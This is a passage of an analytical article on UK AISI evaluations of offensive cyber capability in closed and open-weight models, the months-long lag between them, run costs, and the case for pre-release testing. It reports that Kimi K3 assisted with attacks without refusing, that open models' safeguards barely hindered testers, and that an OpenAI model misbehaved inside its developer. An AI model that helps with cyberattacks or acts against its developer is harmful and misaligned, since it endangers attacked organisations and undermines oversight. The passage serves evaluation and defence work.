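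AISI and the American centre later jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model. It beat GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, but was far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It also helped with attacks without refusing.

Estimates for AI in general are similar. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a gap of four to eight months, based on outside data. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average across a broad range of benchmarks. The estimates may differ because of the choice of tests, since developers can prepare more easily for a public benchmark than for AISI's private tasks. None of these figures measures how long a criminal group would take to put a model to use.

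The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for V4-Pro, which are both open. The open models' safeguards barely slowed AISI down. Once someone has downloaded such a model, its developer can't withdraw it, repair its safeguards or ban the user.

This weakens the case for delaying a closed model just to keep a capability out of reach. If a comparable open model will appear in six months, a one-month delay can't keep the capability from attackers for long. It can give defenders an extra month to prepare, provided that they get access to the closed model or learn what it can do. AISI describes the lag as a window for defenders to act before the same capability becomes available without the same protections.

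The window is useful only if the results arrive early. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, and AISI published its Zero Energy results on 1 December. If a comparable open-weight model took four to seven months to appear, it would come between early January and early April 2027. Organisations that waited for the publication would have one to four months to act, while those that AISI or the NCSC had warned in September would have four to seven. Astra may be harder to match than earlier models, which would give both groups more time.

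Testing a closed model can still be worthwhile when a rival offers an open one. The open model doesn't change the danger of the closed model misbehaving inside the company that developed it, as OpenAI's did. Most customers will also keep using the large companies' products, so it matters whether those products' safeguards work.

The open developers never joined the British and American arrangements, and publishing a model's parameters helps them win users and lets other researchers build on their work, so they are not necessarily trying to avoid tests. But outside tests of these models usually come after release, when nobody can take the model back. A test before release would therefore be more useful for an open-weight model than for a closed one.
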